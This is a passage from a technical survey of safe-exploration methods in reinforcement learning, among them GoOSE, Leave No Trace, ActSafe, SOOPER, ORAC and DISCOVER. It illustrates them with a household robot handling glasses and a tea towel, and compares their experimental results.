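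Turchetta and colleagues prove that, if the assumptions hold, every state GoOSE visits is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a failure probability chosen in advance. The guarantee covers the whole run rather than each attempt separately, so the confidence intervals have to be quite wide. In their experiments, they instead used a fixed width of three standard deviations, which they say keeps the agent safe in practice and makes exploration more efficient. They also took the lower bounds directly from the Gaussian process, because L is hard to estimate for an unknown function. Because of these two changes, the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to the experiments.

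GoOSE also requires a safe way back from each goal, because a robot's actions limit what it can do next. SafeOpt doesn't face this problem because it treats its options as independent. GoOSE takes its solution from SafeMDP, an earlier algorithm described in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016). The robot must be able to reach the goal and return to the earlier safe set, moving only through certified states. A spot behind a row of jars might be level, but GoOSE excludes it if the robot couldn't withdraw its arm without knocking into something.

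GoOSE assumes that every action has one known result. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends it to actions with random results. One of its motivating examples is a household robot pushing unfamiliar objects around a pantry. The robot knows the probabilities of the possible results but not which are safe. Suppose a glass pushed toward the 20 cm mark could end up at 10, 20 or 30 cm. The robot may push it only if all three positions are certified safe and it can get back from each, even after further random slips. This rules out many goals that GoOSE would allow. The version for continuous positions drops the return requirement because it is too hard to compute. The robot still checks that each state is safe, but it might get stuck and fail to finish the task.

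### What happens when the kitchen changes

GoOSE suits learning after deployment better than a density threshold does, because practice can make it more restrictive as well as more permissive. A bad measurement at 10 cm rules out 20 cm, no matter how many times the robot has been there.

Once GoOSE has certified a goal, it never withdraws the certificate. It keeps the highest lower bound it has calculated for each spot, so the safe set can only grow. This is reasonable if q never changes. But if the shelf sags further, new measurements might bring the upper bound at 10 cm down to 0.3 while the lower bound stays at 1.1. The robot would still accept the request at 20 cm. Engineers could treat a lower bound above the upper bound as a sign that something has changed, discard the old measurements and start again from a spot that someone has checked.

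The tea towel on the hob causes a similar problem. Suppose q is the difference between the hob's temperature and the temperature at which the towel scorches. If the hob is cold whenever the robot practises, GoOSE will certify the goal as safe, and the robot will put the towel on the hob while someone is cooking. The engineers could fix this by making the hob's switch part of x, so that "towel on the hob while it is on" is a separate goal with its own interval, but they would have to think of this in advance.

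### Simulated terrain and Mars

Turchetta and colleagues first tested GoOSE on finding the highest point of an unknown function without going below a limit. It converged faster than SafeOpt and a related method, and its advantage was larger in two dimensions, where the safe set has more boundary that is irrelevant to the task.

They then generated 800 grid worlds and asked the agent to find a safe path to a given square. GoOSE needed 2.5 times fewer measurements than SafeMDP, which explores without considering the goal. A third method, SEO, travelled more efficiently than GoOSE but isn't guaranteed to find a path when one exists.

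The final experiment simulated a rover on 16 maps of real Martian terrain. The rover can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the researchers set the limit at 25 to be conservative. The table shows the results as a percentage of SafeMDP's.

| | GoOSE | SEO |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements before finding a path | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Cost of exploration | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computing time per step | 37.8% | 518% |

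GoOSE needed the fewest measurements, but its exploration cost was about 18 times SEO's, which matters for a physical robot that has to move to take each measurement. The researchers suggest that giving distant states a lower priority could reduce the difference. All three comparisons concern efficiency, so they don't show how often GoOSE would enter an unsafe state if its assumptions were wrong. The researchers also adjusted the rover's model of each site using 1,000 measurements from random locations, an advantage that a household robot would lack. They note that satellite images could supply such measurements on Mars.

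### Learning to undo an action

Unlike GoOSE, Leave No Trace works without a numerical measure of safety or a good idea of how quickly that measure can change. Eysenbach and colleagues train two policies together. The forward policy does the task, such as putting the glass on the shelf, and the reset policy returns everything to the starting state, with the glass back on the table. The reset policy has its own reward, which is high in states that resemble the start.

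Before the robot carries out an action a that the forward policy has proposed, it checks the value function of the reset policy. The action goes ahead only if

Q_reset(s, a) > Q_min.

If the reset policy receives 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, Q_reset is roughly the probability that it could still reset successfully after the action. When this value is too low, the robot skips the action and the reset policy takes over, which Eysenbach and colleagues call an early abort. If the reset policy fails N times in a row, a person has to restore the scene (a hard reset).

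Resetting also helps the agent learn. In one simulation, the agent had to catch a ball in a cup. An agent with only a forward policy failed to learn to catch the ball when it was below the cup. Once it caught the ball, it earned the maximum reward by keeping it there, so it had no incentive to practise again. The agent with a reset policy kept dropping the ball and catching it, and it learned the task without any hard resets.

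The aborts can also create a curriculum for the reset policy. In another simulated task, the reset policy had to insert a peg into a hole and the forward policy had to remove it. Each episode began with the peg in the hole. At first, an abort occurred as soon as the peg was slightly out, so the reset policy had only a short distance to cover. As it improved, the aborts came later and it had to insert the peg from further away. An agent that practised only insertion, always starting with the peg outside the hole, never learned the task. The agent with both policies learned it and no longer needed hard resets after about a million steps.

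Leave No Trace produces frontier practice without a separate method for choosing goals. The reset policy always starts near the limit of what it can undo, and success moves that limit outwards. A household robot would practise with the glass at the front of the shelf, and move it further back only after it could reliably retrieve the glass from the front.

### Optimistic and pessimistic aborts

The reset value can be wrong in states the robot has rarely visited. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore train an ensemble of reset value functions, usually 20, and compare three rules for combining them. The optimistic rule aborts only if all the values are below Q_min, the realist rule if their average is, and the pessimistic rule if any value is.

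Suppose three value functions predict 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 for putting the glass behind the jars, and Q_min is 0.4. The pessimistic rule aborts because the lowest prediction, 0.3, is below Q_min. The realist rule lets the robot continue because the average is 0.57, and the optimistic rule does so because the highest prediction is 0.9. If Q_min rises to 0.6, the realist rule also aborts, but the optimistic rule still allows the action.

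The pessimistic rule can block the data that would resolve the disagreement, as a refusal rule applied to practice goals does. This happened in a small grid world, where only the optimistic agent explored efficiently, and the realist and pessimistic agents failed to solve the task when Q_min was too high. GoOSE can resolve a refusal by searching for certified goals that would provide information about the refused one. Leave No Trace has no such search, so a refusal ends only if what the robot learns elsewhere happens to raise the value of the blocked action.

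In the more realistic simulations, the choice of rule made little difference. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that value functions generalise better there than in a grid world, where each square has its own separate value. They also think an ensemble helps mainly by making predictions less biased in unfamiliar states. An agent with a single reset value function failed to learn a pushing task and still needed many hard resets.

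### How many resets it saved

In the pushing task, a simulated arm could knock a puck out of its workspace. Leave No Trace learned somewhat more slowly than standard training but eventually earned the same reward with half as many hard resets. In a task where a simulated cheetah ran along a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many hard resets as standard training and earned substantially more reward.

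These comparisons are weak evidence about accidents because standard training uses a hard reset after every episode, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Much of the reduction therefore comes from automating routine resets. Part of it also comes from allowing more reset attempts before calling a person. With one attempt, Leave No Trace needed 64% fewer hard resets than standard training in the pushing task. Allowing four attempts cut the number by a further factor of 2.5, to about a seventh of the standard number. The extra attempts reduce calls for help after a puck falls to the floor, but they don't prevent the fall.

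The tests that vary Q_min are better evidence that aborts prevent irreversible mistakes, because they change nothing else. In a grid world, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 reduced hard resets by 78% without making the agent slower to solve the task. In the pushing task, raising Q_min to 80 on a scale from 0 to 100 reduced hard resets by 33% with nearly the same reward.

Some mistakes remained because, as Eysenbach and colleagues explain, the robot can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has entered that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset. They also treat every hard reset as equally bad, though they acknowledge that breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. They suggest giving each type of reset its own penalty. All their experiments were in simulation, where the program can compare the current state with the starting state. A real robot would have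 to judge from its cameras whether the glass was back in place and undamaged.

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues) addresses the first limitation by using existing data to learn where dangerous areas are before training the task policy. The robot doesn't have to discover those dangers itself, but someone has to have recorded them first, and the data may not cover goals the robot later sets itself.

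### Harm that can be undone

Both designs treat the ability to return as a condition for practice, but that ability is only indirect evidence of safety. The robot can put a knife on the low table and take it back a minute later, so the reset value is high, but a toddler may have picked it up in the meantime. If the robot leaves the milk out overnight and returns it to the fridge in the morning, a reset reward based only on the carton's position would be at its maximum even if the milk had spoiled.

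A strict reset rule would also block many useful actions, because they can't be undone. It would stop a robot from making an omelette, since no policy can put an egg back in its shell, but would still allow unsafe uses of a knife that can be reset. Leave No Trace assumes that the robot can reset from at least one state in which it has fully completed the task, which excludes most cooking.

GoOSE is better in this respect because it checks q as well as whether the robot can get back. If q measures the distance between the knife and the nearest child, the robot can refuse to put the knife on the table even though it could easily remove it. But q covers only the hazards that someone thought to measure, as with the failure states in SALT. Leave No Trace can catch some hazards that nobody listed, since a broken glass doesn't match the starting state, whatever broke it. A robot could reasonably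 use both checks, with exceptions to the reset rule for things like eggs.

### A safety policy that stops learning

In Leave No Trace, the policy that rescues the robot is itself still learning. Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, instead train a safety policy in simulation, then freeze it. A goal-conditioned policy learns from scratch by practising on randomly chosen goals. The safety policy takes over when its critics predict that returning to a safe state would take too long or pass too close to a failure. To be cautious, the method averages the worst 10% of predicted outcomes.

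The experiments used a simulated cart balancing a pole and a simulated drone. Doing nothing is unsafe in both tasks, because the pole or the drone falls. With the best versions of the safer method, the cart made at most 27 mistakes in any run of 500,000 training steps and the drone at most 7 in a million, and some runs had none. Ordinary goal-conditioned training with hindsight relabelling made far more mistakes on both tasks, but it reached about 98% of the cart's goals, compared with 70% for the safer method. On the drone, the two had similar success rates, although the safer method's results varied more.

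The cart's success rate is lower partly because the safety policy tends to stop the cart from reaching goals near the ends of the track. The safety policy is frozen, so practice can't remove these refusals, even if the goal-conditioned policy becomes good enough to reach the goals safely. GoOSE would postpone such a goal and look for evidence nearby.

The thresholds for switching control had a large effect on both mistakes and goals reached. When the safety policy took over at a predicted return time of 30 steps, the cart made no mistakes but reached few of its goals. Raising the threshold to 70 steps let it reach more goals, but it also made many more mistakes. The best compromise was for the safety policy to take over at 70 steps and hand back control only when the prediction fell below 30. On the drone, a similar gap between the two thresholds made things worse, so engineers would have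 to tune them for each robot.

The quality of the safety policy mattered just as much. The researchers trained four safety policies for the cart, changing only the random seed, and ran three rounds of practice with each. One policy allowed no mistakes, while the worst allowed more than 25 in a single round.

With the best-compromise thresholds, the cart made all its mistakes while the safety policy was in control, so that policy had taken over too late. In the failure that the researchers present as typical, the safety policy's critics disagreed enormously just before the mistake. Their disagreement also rose and fell as control passed between the two policies. The researchers explain that the goal-conditioned policy heads for states that the safety policy rarely visited in training. Practice therefore takes the robot where its safety estimate is least reliable, and a curriculum that favoured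 unfamiliar goals would probably do so more often.

Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues suggest that during pretraining in simulation, the safety policy could seek out states where the critics disagree strongly, and that during practice, a robot could switch to the safety policy when disagreement is high. This division would be sensible because mistakes in simulation are harmless. But they haven't tested either idea, and one failure doesn't show how often the critics disagree when no failure is coming. The switch could also come too late, because the safety policy would take over in the very states where it has had the least training.

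They also suggest that the safety policy keep learning during practice, which could extend the range of goals the robot can reach. Some of the cart's refusals would then be temporary, but every update would also change the critics that determine when the safety policy takes over, so the researchers would have to recalibrate the thresholds.

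## Exploring and holding back on one uncertainty estimate in ActSafe and SOOPER

Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues suggest that a robot could seek out uncertain states in simulation and retreat from them during practice. ActSafe and SOOPER do both at once in the same environment. Each learns one model of how the environment responds to actions and estimates the model's uncertainty, σ. A high σ makes an action look both more attractive to explore and more dangerous.

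The two effects don't cancel because they enter separate calculations. Both systems use constrained reinforcement learning, in which each step produces a cost as well as a reward, and designers set a budget d for the expected total cost of an episode. The household robot's cost might be 1 for a bump and 5 for a breakage. Uncertainty raises an action's value in one calculation and its estimated cost in the other. As long as the estimated cost stays within the budget, the increase doesn't count against the more uncertain action.

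### Choosing the most uncertain safe policy

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, train a model that gives a predicted next state μ(s, a) and an uncertainty σ(s, a) for each state and action. Many different environments could have produced the data so far. ActSafe treats an environment f as plausible if its next states always lie within βσ(s, a) of the prediction, where β sets the width of the margin. A policy π counts as safe if

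max over plausible f of J_c(π, f) ≤ d,

where J_c(π, f) is the expected total cost of following π in f. From the safe policies, ActSafe picks the one with the largest expected sum of σ over an episode.

Suppose, for example, that the household robot has a budget of 10 and is considering three ways to move a glass.

| Policy | Expected cost across plausible models | Summed σ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
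| Carry it along the usual route | 1 to 2 | 0.2 | Safe |
| Carry it round the fruit bowl | 4 to 9 | 0.8 | Safe, and chosen |
| Slide it behind the jars | 2 to 15 | 2.5 | Excluded |

The robot excludes the third policy, which is the most uncertain, as the refusal rule C_τ would. But all three policies share one model, so when the robot carries the glass round the fruit bowl, it learns something about how the glass moves that also applies to the third policy. If this narrows the third policy's range to between 3 and 8, the policy becomes available. If the range narrows to between 11 and 14, the policy stays excluded, this time because the whole range is above the cost limit.

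ActSafe ignores the task reward during this phase. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to maximising the reward under the same safety condition.

### ActSafe's guarantee and tests

As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy ActSafe tries stays within the budget. The proof requires at least one policy that is safe from the start, dynamics that a Gaussian process can model, and Gaussian noise. Small changes in the state or action must also have limited effects. The theorem also gives a number of episodes that is enough for ActSafe to find a nearly optimal policy among those it can reach by expanding the safe set. That number grows at least with the sixth power of the episode's length, though the agent may need far fewer episodes.

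In the experiments closest to the theory, ActSafe explored two simulated tasks, a pendulum and a pole on a cart, for ten episodes each. It incurred no safety cost, while a version that relied on the average prediction did, as did OPAX, an earlier method that seeks uncertainty without regard to safety. ActSafe ended with a lower reward than either.

For tasks with camera images, ActSafe replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks and measured σ by how much their predictions differed. Checking every plausible model is impractical there, so it added λσ to the cost of each step and treated λ as a setting to tune. The theorem therefore doesn't cover these experiments. ActSafe broke the safety limit much less than the methods it was compared with, but usually earned somewhat less reward.

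The agents also had a warm-up of 200,000 steps with no penalty for unsafe behaviour. That was only 4% of the training budget, but a robot that acts ten times a second would take about five and a half hours to complete it. As and colleagues suggest running the warm-up under supervision or in a simulator. In one test, they trained the agent in a simulator for 300,000 steps and then changed the motor and the floor's damping. Without the uncertainty penalty and their safety-oriented optimiser, the agent didn't always adapt safely.

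Another comparison suggests that safety limits can speed up exploration. In a task that rewarded the agent only for balancing a pole near the centre of a track, ActSafe learned enough from a million exploratory steps, while OPAX needed 1.25 million. The limit kept ActSafe's cart near the centre, so it had less to explore and found the rewarded states sooner. This helps only when the useful states lie inside the safe region. If the household robot's limits kept it away from the high shelf, it would learn faster about the rest of the kitchen but little about the shelf.

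### One decision in SOOPER

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) criticises this separate exploration phase because the agent may perform arbitrarily badly until the phase ends. The paper's system, SOOPER, learns the task from the start. It adds a bonus proportional to σ to the task reward, which draws the agent towards uncertain regions.

SOOPER also needs a fallback policy that is safe but may be slow or clumsy. Engineers can train one in a simulator or from recorded data. Before each action, SOOPER estimates what would happen if the robot took that action and then let the fallback policy finish the episode. Without discounting, the estimated cost is

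Q_c(s, a) = E[ Σ (c(sₜ, aₜ) + λσ(sₜ, aₜ)) ],

where the first action in the sum is the proposed one and the fallback policy chooses the rest. SOOPER adds the cost already incurred in the episode. If the total is below d, the robot takes the action. Otherwise the fallback policy acts.

Suppose the household robot has a budget of 10 and has already incurred a cost of 4 by bumping into things. It is about to move a wine glass towards the high shelf, and λ is 5.

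| Situation | Cost so far | Predicted cost | Summed σ | Total | Who acts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 4 | 3 | 1.0 | 4 + 3 + 5 × 1.0 = 12 | Fallback policy |
| After harmless practice nearby | 4 | 3 | 0.4 | 4 + 3 + 5 × 0.4 = 9 | Learned policy |
| After practice that revealed a hazard | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 4 + 7 + 5 × 0.1 = 11.5 | Fallback policy |

The third row shows the main advantage over a threshold on rarity or disagreement. Practice has made the movement familiar and almost eliminated the robot's uncertainty about it, but the robot still holds back because practice also raised the predicted cost.

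The bonus also sums σ along the path of the policy that is learning, while the penalty follows the fallback policy after the first step. If the robot nudges a heavy jar in the middle of the counter, it may be unable to predict how far the jar will slide, but the fallback policy can let go. The penalty then includes little beyond the uncertainty of the nudge. Near the edge of the counter, letting go might not stop the jar from falling, so the uncertainty continues after the switch and the penalty is larger. SOOPER therefore penalizes an uncertain action least where the fallback policy's results are predictable.

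### Ending simulated episodes at the switch

The learning policy trains mostly on episodes that SOOPER simulates with its model. When the fallback policy would take over, the simulated episode ends and the agent receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the fallback policy would earn from that point.

For example, suppose the fallback policy always puts the glass on the counter, which earns 6. A direct route to the shelf would earn 12 but triggers the fallback policy at the first step, so in simulation it also earns 6. A slower route that never triggers the fallback policy earns 9. If we ignore the bonus, the agent learns the slower route. If later data lowers the uncertainty on the direct route, simulated episodes on that route will continue to the shelf, and the agent can learn to take it.

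Wendl and colleagues tested a version of SOOPER that didn't end simulated episodes when the fallback policy would intervene. On a simulated race car and a cart with a pole, its costs stayed high because training gave it no information about when those interventions would happen. With the endings in place, costs fell and the agent used the fallback policy less and less.

This result is useful for refusal as well as for learning. A robot trained without regard to its safety filter can keep proposing actions that the filter overrides, as happened in some of Seo and colleagues' runs that ended in timeouts. SOOPER gives the agent an incentive to find another way to reach its goal.

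### What the safety theorem assumes

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER stays within the budget in every learning episode. The proof makes assumptions about noise and smoothness similar to ActSafe's, and requires the model's margins of error to contain the true dynamics. It also requires a fallback policy that keeps the expected cost within the budget under every model consistent with the robot's prior knowledge.

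The theorem specifies how large λ must be:

λ = C × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √n)β / w,

where C is at least the largest possible cost of one step, n is the number of values that describe the state, and w is the standard deviation of the random disturbances. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 9, β = 2 and w = 0.1, λ is 7,920. In the wine-glass decision, the robot could then proceed only if the summed uncertainty were below about 0.0004. With no discounting at all, the formula gives an infinite λ, so the 5 in the example is purely illustrative. The guarantee is mathematically sound under its assumptions, but a robot with this λ might hand over to the fallback policy almost all the time.

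The budget applies to the expected cost, so it permits rare disasters. A 1% chance of an accident with a cost of 500 adds only 5 to the expected total. Wendl and colleagues leave limits on the probability of entering particular states to future work. They also assume that someone or something resets the environment after each episode.

### Benchmarks and a race car

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including making robots walk and moving a robot to a target without hitting obstacles. They trained the fallback policies in one version of each task and ran SOOPER in another, which differed in properties such as friction, motor strength or torso length. SOOPER stayed within the budget on every task, and its final reward was similar to or higher than that of any competitor that also did so. The competitors included SAILR, an earlier method that also ends training episodes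 when a backup policy intervenes.

The cost figures are mostly averages over 128 runs, repeated with five random seeds. They match the theorem, which also concerns averages, but individual runs can go well over the budget even when the average stays within it.

On hardware, SOOPER controlled a remote-controlled race car that chose an action 60 times a second and had to reach a point behind three tyres. The fallback policy came from a simulator. Across five repetitions, the measured cost stayed within the limit throughout training, and by the end SOOPER earned about twice the fallback policy's reward. It also improved safely when the fallback policy came from 25,000 recorded steps on the real car. These results are much stronger evidence for learning after deployment than the simulations, because the car improved through its own practice in the real world. However, the course and obstacles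 stayed the same, so the experiment didn't test an unfamiliar setting, such as a new kitchen.

The quality of the fallback policy also affects learning. In one test, the researchers halved the target size from 0.3 to 0.15. SOOPER used a policy trained on the larger target as both its fallback and its starting point, and learned the harder task. A version whose fallback only braked was safe but learned more slowly. Agents that learned their main policy from scratch failed to learn the task within 200 episodes, whichever fallback they used.

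### Too much or too little of either

Wendl and colleagues varied the two uses of σ separately while the agent learned to swing a pole upright on a cart. A larger λ gave more protection against errors in the model and kept the agent within the budget more reliably, while reducing its reward only slightly.

An intermediate exploration bonus worked best. If the bonus was too small, the agent didn't explore enough to expand the region where it could act, while too large a bonus kept it exploring when it could have been earning rewards. As expected from the theory, the exact size mattered less over longer training runs, because the bonus shrinks as uncertainty falls.

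These tests are evidence that engineers can use one estimate for both purposes and weight it differently for each. A household robot could have a large λ because glass breaks easily, and a small bonus because its owner wants it to finish tidying up.

### Errors in the uncertainty and gaps in the cost

If σ is too low, both uses fail. Suppose an accurate estimate of the summed uncertainty in the wine-glass decision is 1.0, but the ensemble's estimate is 0.4. The total is then 9 instead of 12, and the robot proceeds. The bonus is also too small, so the robot has less incentive to collect the data that would correct the error. It may discover the error only when the task leads it into that situation and something breaks. If σ is too high, the robot is safe but hands over too often, and its bonus draws it towards places where it has little left to learn.

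SOOPER estimates σ from the spread of an ensemble's predictions. Wendl and colleagues found these estimates reliable in their experiments, and SOOPER stayed safe when they added random disturbances of up to an eighth of each action's full range. But the networks in the ensemble can share an error, as the critic networks in Zhang and colleagues' work can. Recalibration helps only with data that resemble the robot's practice.

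A cost function that omits a harm is harder to fix. If the costs include bumps and breakages but not fire, practising with the tea towel on a cold hob lowers λσ towards zero and adds no cost, so the robot comes to accept the action, as it did with Skew-Fit's density and with GoOSE.

Wendl and colleagues extend the theory to robots that have to learn the cost function from experience. They replace the known cost with a pessimistic estimate, which is the predicted cost plus a multiple of its uncertainty. This would help a robot that has rarely broken a glass, because the cost of breaking one would still be uncertain. It wouldn't help with the towel unless the robot received a cost for fire. On the race car, the cost counted the energy of collisions with the tyres and any time spent outside the arena, so a learned cost would cover only those events.

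### Treating uncertain costs as low

The risk of pessimism is that an agent may avoid a good option forever because it has overestimated the cost. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, address this with a method called ORAC, which explores using an optimistic cost estimate:

estimated cost = average prediction − β × disagreement between cost critics.

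With this sign, more uncertainty makes an action look safer. If the wine-glass decision used −λσ, the total would be 4 + 3 − 5 = 2 with a summed uncertainty of 1.0, and 5 with a summed uncertainty of 0.4. The robot would proceed in both cases and would calculate more room in its budget in the more uncertain case.

ORAC is cautious about randomness in the environment and optimistic only about uncertainty that comes from gaps in its data. In one test, an agent could take a short path, which usually had a cost of 2 but had a cost of 20 if a guard was present, or a long path, which always had a cost of 4. It had to keep the average cost of its worst 5% of episodes below 5, so the long path was the right choice. With a 15% chance of a guard, ORAC learned the long path in all ten runs, and a method without optimistic exploration learned it in six. With a 10% chance, ORAC learned it in eight runs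 and the other method in three. The other method seems to have failed because it overestimated the cost of the long path and so never tried it enough to correct the estimate.

The gains were smaller in more realistic simulations. On a button-pressing task, the limit on the average cost of the worst half of episodes was 10. ORAC's average was 9.6 and the other method's was 11.9. Both methods exceeded a stricter version of the limit. In a simulation of managing a building's energy use, both stayed within the limit, and ORAC earned a higher reward.

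McCarthy and colleagues state that ORAC doesn't guarantee safe exploration. It is designed to produce a policy that is safe after training. This is sensible in a simulator, but a household robot should use the pessimistic estimate after deployment.

*SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) uses uncertainty only to make the agent cautious, and gives it no reason to visit the places it is uncertain about. The method measures how sensitive the policy is to small changes in its parameters, and calculates each training update from a nearby, worse version of the policy. This gives rare unsafe actions more influence on learning. SHAPO also addresses a gap in SOOPER's σ, which measures uncertainty about the environment but not about the policy.

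### Filtering what the agent imagines

*Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues) uses one uncertainty estimate both to encourage exploration and to reject data. The agent learns from imagined rollouts, sequences of events that its world model generates. Five small networks predict what the agent will observe next, and the method adds their disagreement to the reward. This favours rollouts at the edge of what the model can predict, where a real attempt would be informative.

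Rollouts far beyond that edge contain events that could never happen, so the agent would learn the wrong lessons from them. The filter flags an imagined step if its disagreement is more than two standard deviations above the running average for that step, and discards the rollout if it flags at least a quarter of the steps. Each step has its own average because uncertainty grows as the model predicts further ahead. Using one average for all steps worked less well.

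In a driving simulator, the agent drove 502 metres on average, compared with 391 for DreamerV3, the method it builds on. The bonus and the filter each improved the reward on their own, and the combination did best. However, crash intensity rose by 25%, from 2,449 to 3,064. Longer drives may account for this, since distance rose by 28%, but there is no sign that the filter made driving safer.

That is unsurprising, because the filter removes imagined data and never blocks a real action. The filter would also be a poor refusal rule because its threshold is relative to a running average. If a robot moved to a new kitchen and all its uncertainties doubled, the filter would flag many rollouts at first. But the running average would absorb half of the change after about 140 training batches, and the filter would then treat much of the new uncertainty as normal. Liu and colleagues want this flexibility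 because the range of situations the model knows keeps changing during learning. A refusal threshold should loosen only when the robot has evidence that it can act safely.

### What it would take to judge goals

None of these systems decides whether to accept a goal. ActSafe evaluates whole policies, SOOPER evaluates an action in a particular state, ORAC adjusts actions, and Liu and colleagues' filter evaluates imagined rollouts. If someone asks SOOPER's robot to put the wine glass on the high shelf, it will start towards the shelf and may switch to the fallback policy halfway there. GoOSE uses one estimate both to postpone goals and to choose where to measure, but the estimate is of a measured hazard, and the goals don't come from a practice curriculum.

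A version of SOOPER for goals would need a policy that takes the goal as an input, and it would also need to estimate whether the robot will succeed. Any check based on cost alone would allow the goal of standing the bottle upright in the shallow drawer, because trying is harmless, even though the robot would fail every time.

SOOPER's simulated episodes could provide the estimate. Before accepting a request, the robot could simulate 100 attempts with each network in its ensemble and count how many reach the goal before the fallback policy would take over. To be pessimistic, it would use the lowest count and might require that count to be at least 90. For practice, it could rank goals by the uncertainty accumulated in the same simulated attempts. The table shows invented results for the three goals used earlier.

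| Goal | Lowest number of successes in 100 | Summed σ | Accept a request? | Priority for practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug on the table | 96 | 0.1 | Yes | Low |
| Glass on the high shelf | 25 | 1.6 | No | High |
| Bottle in the shallow drawer | 0 | 0.1 | No | Low |

The robot handles all three goals correctly because it computes two different numbers from one model. With summed σ alone, it would again treat the mug and the bottle the same.

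The robot refuses requests for the glass but can still practice fetching it, which avoids much of the conflict between refusal and curriculum. C_τ removed such goals from practice altogether. Here, the robot can start an attempt at the shelf, and the fallback policy ends it as soon as the estimated cost reaches the budget. An attempt that stops halfway doesn't get the person their glass, but it is still useful practice. As the robot learns, its attempts can go further, and the number of simulated successes should rise.

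This design would rely heavily on the model, because the robot would have to simulate goals it has never reached. Engineers would need to check the simulated success rates against real attempts after each update.

The budget would also need to limit the total cost across attempts. If each practice attempt may have an expected cost of 1, and the robot makes 30 attempts a night, the expected total could reach 30. That is equivalent to six broken glasses at a cost of 5 each, even though every attempt stays within its own budget. A nightly budget would prevent this, but the curriculum would then have to select which goals are worth using it on.

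## Practising towards a requested goal with DISCOVER

A robot can make better use of limited practice if it knows what it is practising for. Suppose someone asks it to put a wine glass on a high shelf, which it can't do yet. VDS would have it practise goals that its critics disagree about, anywhere in the kitchen. *DISCOVER* describes a curriculum that selects goals leading towards the shelf, so the robot responds to the request by practising instead of refusing. The paper presents this as a form of test-time training, in which an agent receives one hard goal, g*, and learns whatever that goal requires.

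### Scoring an intermediate goal

At the start of each episode, DISCOVER picks the goal g with the highest score:

score(g) = α[V(s₀, g) + βσ(s₀, g)] + (1 − α)[V(g, g*) + βσ(g, g*)]

Here s₀ is the starting state, and V and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the critics' predictions. Each step gives a reward of −1 until the robot reaches its goal, so V(s₀, g) is high when g is easy to reach, which the paper calls achievability. A large σ(s₀, g) counts as novelty, because the critics' predictions of how well the robot can reach g still differ. The second bracket measures relevance, which is high if g is predicted to be close to the requested goal, or if the predictions differ enough that it might be. α sets the balance between the brackets, and β sets the weight of the standard deviations.

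In an invented example with α = 0.5 and β = 1, the robot chooses between three places for the glass.

| Practice goal | V(s₀, g) | σ(s₀, g) | V(g, g*) | σ(g, g*) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: on the counter | −5 | 0.2 | −45 | 2 | −23.9 |
| B: on the low shelf | −20 | 6 | −25 | 6 | −16.5 |
| C: on top of the fridge | −48 | 1 | −15 | 5 | −28.5 |

B scores 0.5(−20 + 6) + 0.5(−25 + 6) = −16.5, so the robot practises with the low shelf. The counter is easy but far from the target. The top of the fridge is close to the target, but the robot has put the glass there only once, by luck, and the critics' estimates all indicate that it would almost certainly fail again.

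With α = 0.5, the score has a simple interpretation. If the policy is optimal and later steps aren't discounted, a route through g can't be shorter than the shortest route to g*, so

V(s₀, g) + V(g, g*) ≤ V(s₀, g*).

The score is half of an optimistic estimate of the left side. The predicted routes take 50 steps through A, 45 through B and 63 through C. B would therefore rank first even without the disagreement terms, which only widen its lead.

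DISCOVER chooses only among goals that the robot has already achieved, which at first means just the starting state. Once the robot reaches its practice goal, it acts at random until the episode ends, and the new states it finds become candidates for later episodes. Early in training, the relevance estimates V(g, g*) are low everywhere. They become higher for goals in the right direction only after the robot has found states nearer the target.

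### Keeping the success rate near one half

The value of α determines how hard the practice goals are. In the example, the robot would choose the fridge for α below about 0.21, the low shelf between 0.21 and 0.72, and the counter above that. DISCOVER adjusts α during training so that the robot reaches about half of its practice goals.

The published formula for this adjustment appears to have the wrong sign. It reads

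α ← α + η(p − p*),

where p is the success rate over recent episodes, p* is the desired rate and η is 0.01. After too many failures, p − p* is negative, so α would fall and the goals would become even harder. The text of the paper describes the opposite, with α rising when the agent achieves too few of its goals. The experiments support the text. Fixing α at 0 produced goals that were too hard, and fixing it at 0.5 produced goals that were too easy. The adaptive runs also started at α = 0 and rose to an average of about 0.15, which the printed formula wouldn't allow while the agent was failing too often. The last term should therefore be η(p* − p).

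With that correction, a robot that starts at α = 0 first tries the top of the fridge. If it fails every time and its estimates don't change, α rises by 0.005 per episode, and after 43 episodes the robot switches to the low shelf. Once it succeeds there more than half the time, α falls and the robot returns to harder goals.

### Mazes and a simulated arm

The researchers tested DISCOVER on three kinds of simulated task, each in a simple and a hard version, with ten random seeds. A four-legged robot had to cross a maze, a robot arm had to move a cube to a target (sometimes around obstacles), and a point had to find its way through randomly generated mazes with two or more dimensions.

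The researchers compared DISCOVER with four other ways of choosing practice goals: always aiming at the target and relying on hindsight relabelling, sampling achieved goals uniformly, using MEGA limited to goals that still seemed reachable, and using DISCOVER's achievability and novelty terms without the relevance term. DISCOVER learned to reach the target faster than all four, with the largest gains on the hard versions. With the arm, always aiming at the target worked better than some of the undirected curricula. The researchers attribute this to the open workspace, where an undirected agent can spend its time moving the cube to places unrelated to the target.

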